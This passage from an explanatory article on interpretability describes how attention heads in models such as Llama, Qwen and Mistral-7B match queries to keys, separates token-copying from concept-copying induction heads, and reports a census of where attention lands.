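The entries for size vanish because the key's size is random. The difference, which the researchers call a contrastive covariance, has rank 1, so colour occupies a single dimension, the first axis of both the query and the key. In real heads, features don't line up with the axes this neatly, so the researchers find their directions by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions ordered by importance.

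The sum of the difference matrix's diagonal entries, here 4, is the average gap in score between keys that share the property and keys that don't. If the head avoided the wanted colour, with q = (−2c, s), the difference would be [[−4, 0], [0, 0]]. The method would find the same single dimension, but with query and key pointing in opposite directions, so evidence for matching has to come from how the two align.

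Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. Separate random maps turned these properties into vectors for the query and for the items, so the vectors had no built-in resemblance, but the heads learned to align them. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping two items' keys in these dimensions moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, the properties overlapped and the method could not separate them cleanly.

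The researchers then studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In one task, they gave the model a list of items, such as fruits, animals and vehicles, and asked for those in one category. They selected the three heads that attended most selectively to the right items. In the main examples from Llama, each of five categories took up one dimension, and queries for a category aligned with the keys of its members. When the researchers swapped two items' keys within these five dimensions, much, but not all, of the attention moved.

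This is good evidence for feature-level matching and fits the idea that attention groups words by concept, but the group consists of the items in the list. The attending token is the last one in the prompt and need not be a fruit, so it can attend to the fruits without resembling them.

The second task was to remember which object was in which box. Nine statements such as "the jam is in box Z" preceded a question about one object, and nine heads attended to the correct box label at least 30% of the time. The label "Z" has nothing in common with jam, so its key must carry information from the surrounding sentence, as in induction. Lee and colleagues found two kinds:

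- The identity of the object, which usually took up nine or ten dimensions.
- Its place in the list, such as second, which usually took up two or three.

Swapping either the name information or the order information moved part of the attention from the correct box to another, and swapping both moved most of it. A breakdown of one head's scores also left a visible part that neither kind of information explained. So a single score in these models combines a match by name, a match by order and probably other terms.

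The method cannot show how typical such matches are, because researchers have to know which property to look for, and Lee and colleagues chose heads that already attended to the right items. A head that pairs unlike features would go unnoticed unless someone tested for that pair.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Induction heads in large models also differ in what they copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name.

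To find the second kind, they used words that the tokenizer splits, such as "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contained random tokens, then such a word, then the same random tokens and the first piece of the word. The second prompt had different random tokens in place of everything before the repetition, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output just before the word's first piece in the first prompt, transferred it to the second, and measured how much the probability of the second piece, "ax", rose. A head that raises this probability from that position must be copying more than the next token. To find token-copying heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

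Token-copying heads and concept-copying heads were mostly separate, though some heads did a little of both. The two kinds attended to different tokens. When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token-copying heads attended to "window", while concept-copying heads attended to "ane", where the model has processed the whole word.

An ordinary induction key would not make a head attend to "ane", because the token before it is "p". If the current token is "the", the key at "ane" needs to record that "the" came before the entire word. The one-token shift in the simple circuit thus seems to become a one-word shift. Feucht and colleagues did not break down the queries and keys, so their work does not show which features produce this match.

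Their ablations show that the two kinds of head matter for different tasks. They replaced the outputs of the chosen heads with average values and asked the model to copy or translate lists of words. In Llama 2 7B:

| Heads removed | Random tokens | English words | Translations, synonyms, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-copying | Fails | Unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Concept-copying | Unaffected | Unaffected | Accuracy drops |

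The model can still copy English words after losing either set of heads because the other set can copy them too. Results were similar in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but the effects of removing token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

When researchers removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been copying word for word. The same treatment led Llama 3 8B to turn a Python loop into a shorter expression with the same meaning. The researchers also took the outputs of 80 concept-copying heads in Llama 2 from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

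These results support a role for shared concepts in attention, but mainly in what heads copy rather than in what they match on. A head can find a word by its context and then copy the word's meaning.

### How common each kind of match is

None of these experiments shows how often heads match in each way. Mark Oskin comes closer in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, which surveys attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. The model read 2,048-token extracts from four novels, with 102,400 attending positions in total.

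About 60% of all attention went to "sinks", mainly the start token, other early tokens and line breaks. Heads attend to these when they have nothing to read. Oskin left them out and sorted the remaining attention by where it landed:

| Attended token | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2 to 64 back | 37.2% |
| Content words 65 or more back | 18.4% |
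| Function words 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Token after the last copy of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, matched on a middle-layer state | 1.7% |
| An earlier copy of the current token | 1.5% |
| The token before that copy | 1.0% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |

The classic induction target therefore receives less than 2% of the attention outside the sinks, or about 0.7% of all attention. A looser version, which matches on a state from the middle of the model, receives 3.4% of the attention outside the sinks. The classic target includes only the token after the most recent copy, and a head may well attend to what followed an earlier one.

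Attention to identical tokens, the simplest case of token-level similarity, is equally rare at 1.5%. The previous token gets several times as much attention and is the most common target for 214 heads. But hardly any head specialises. For the median head, the most common type of target accounts for only 23% of attention outside the sinks, which fits the view that heads combine several kinds of match.

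The census records where attention lands, but not why. Attention to a previous token could come from position, as in Gemma 7B, or from matching a pair such as "first name" and "title before a name". A head that attends from "puppy" to "dog" would fall under nearby tokens or distant content words, so the table doesn't show how often related words attend to each other.

A separate test by Oskin suggests that matching by concept works mainly at short range, at least in the models he tested. He hid an item in a long text among three similar ones and asked about it. When the question repeated the item's own word, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten from 32,000 tokens away. When the question only described the item, for example by calling a cat "the pet", models did as well from 1,000 tokens away but almost never succeeded from 32,000.

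Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed the query-key product for all pairs of features in a dictionary from the weights alone. They classed about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models as semantic, meaning linked to a coherent set of tokens such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". In most layers of these models, the other features had larger products with their best partners than the semantic features did. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, features that recognise particular input tokens could have the larger products instead.

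Many strong matches involve features with no obvious set of words behind them, which is some evidence against token-level similarity as a general account. The result is compatible with feature-level matching, since a feature for a role or a position could fail the test and still match its counterpart. The calculation also includes pairs that may never occur together in real text.

### Longer matches and the weight of a small share

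If induction compares contexts, a longer shared context should attract more attention. Oskin tested this by counting how many tokens before the attended one repeat the end of the current text. In "dear Aunt Sally … dear Aunt", "Sally" follows a match of two tokens. He divided the attention on such tokens by the head's average at the same distance, so that 1 means no preference:

| Length of match | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
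|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| A head in layer 20 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| The strongest induction head, in layer 18 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |

Of the 107 heads with a value of at least 3 for a single token, 101 had values at least 50% higher for longer matches. Most of the increase comes from the second token. In six of the 13 heads that Oskin examined individually, matches of three or more tokens did no better than matches of two. Heads may also differ in the match lengths they respond to. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) distinguished induction heads that respond to long matches from those that respond to short ones.

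The 13 heads do more than compare the last few tokens. All of them read from earlier occurrences of the current word, and Oskin tested how well copying what followed the selected occurrence predicted the model's next token. He compared this with rules that select an occurrence from the text alone, for example by finding the longest matching context. The heads and the longest-match rule selected the same occurrence only about half the time. When they differed and the heads were right, the heads' occurrence usually had no preceding token in common with the current text, but it tended to come from the same scene or concern the same person. These are by definition cases where the longest match failed, so they overstate how little the heads depend on exact repetition, but they do indicate that the heads also match on broader context.

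A share of 1.7% is a poor measure of how much the model relies on induction. A head that gives 90% of its attention to an induction target at one token in fifty averages only 1.8%, yet it may determine the prediction at that token. Induction is also concentrated in a few heads. One of them, in layer 18, gave 51% of its attention outside the sinks to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

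What a head adds to the residual stream depends on the values it reads as well as its attention weights, so attention alone does not measure influence. For this reason, Feucht and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector. In the census, the current token, the previous token and the tokens 9 to 16 positions back together received 21.7% of attention. Rules based on copying from these positions improved Oskin's prediction of the model's output by at most 0.08 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 for the heads that read earlier occurrences. This comparison is incomplete, because a previous-token head can be essential for building the keys of later heads without predicting anything itself.

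Only removing heads tests their causal role. Removing 32 token-copying heads, about 3% of the total, made Llama 2 7B paraphrase instead of copying exactly, so a small share of a model's heads can be necessary for exact copying. Oskin removed no heads from Mistral-7B. Copying a sentence on request also depends far more on induction than reading a novel does.
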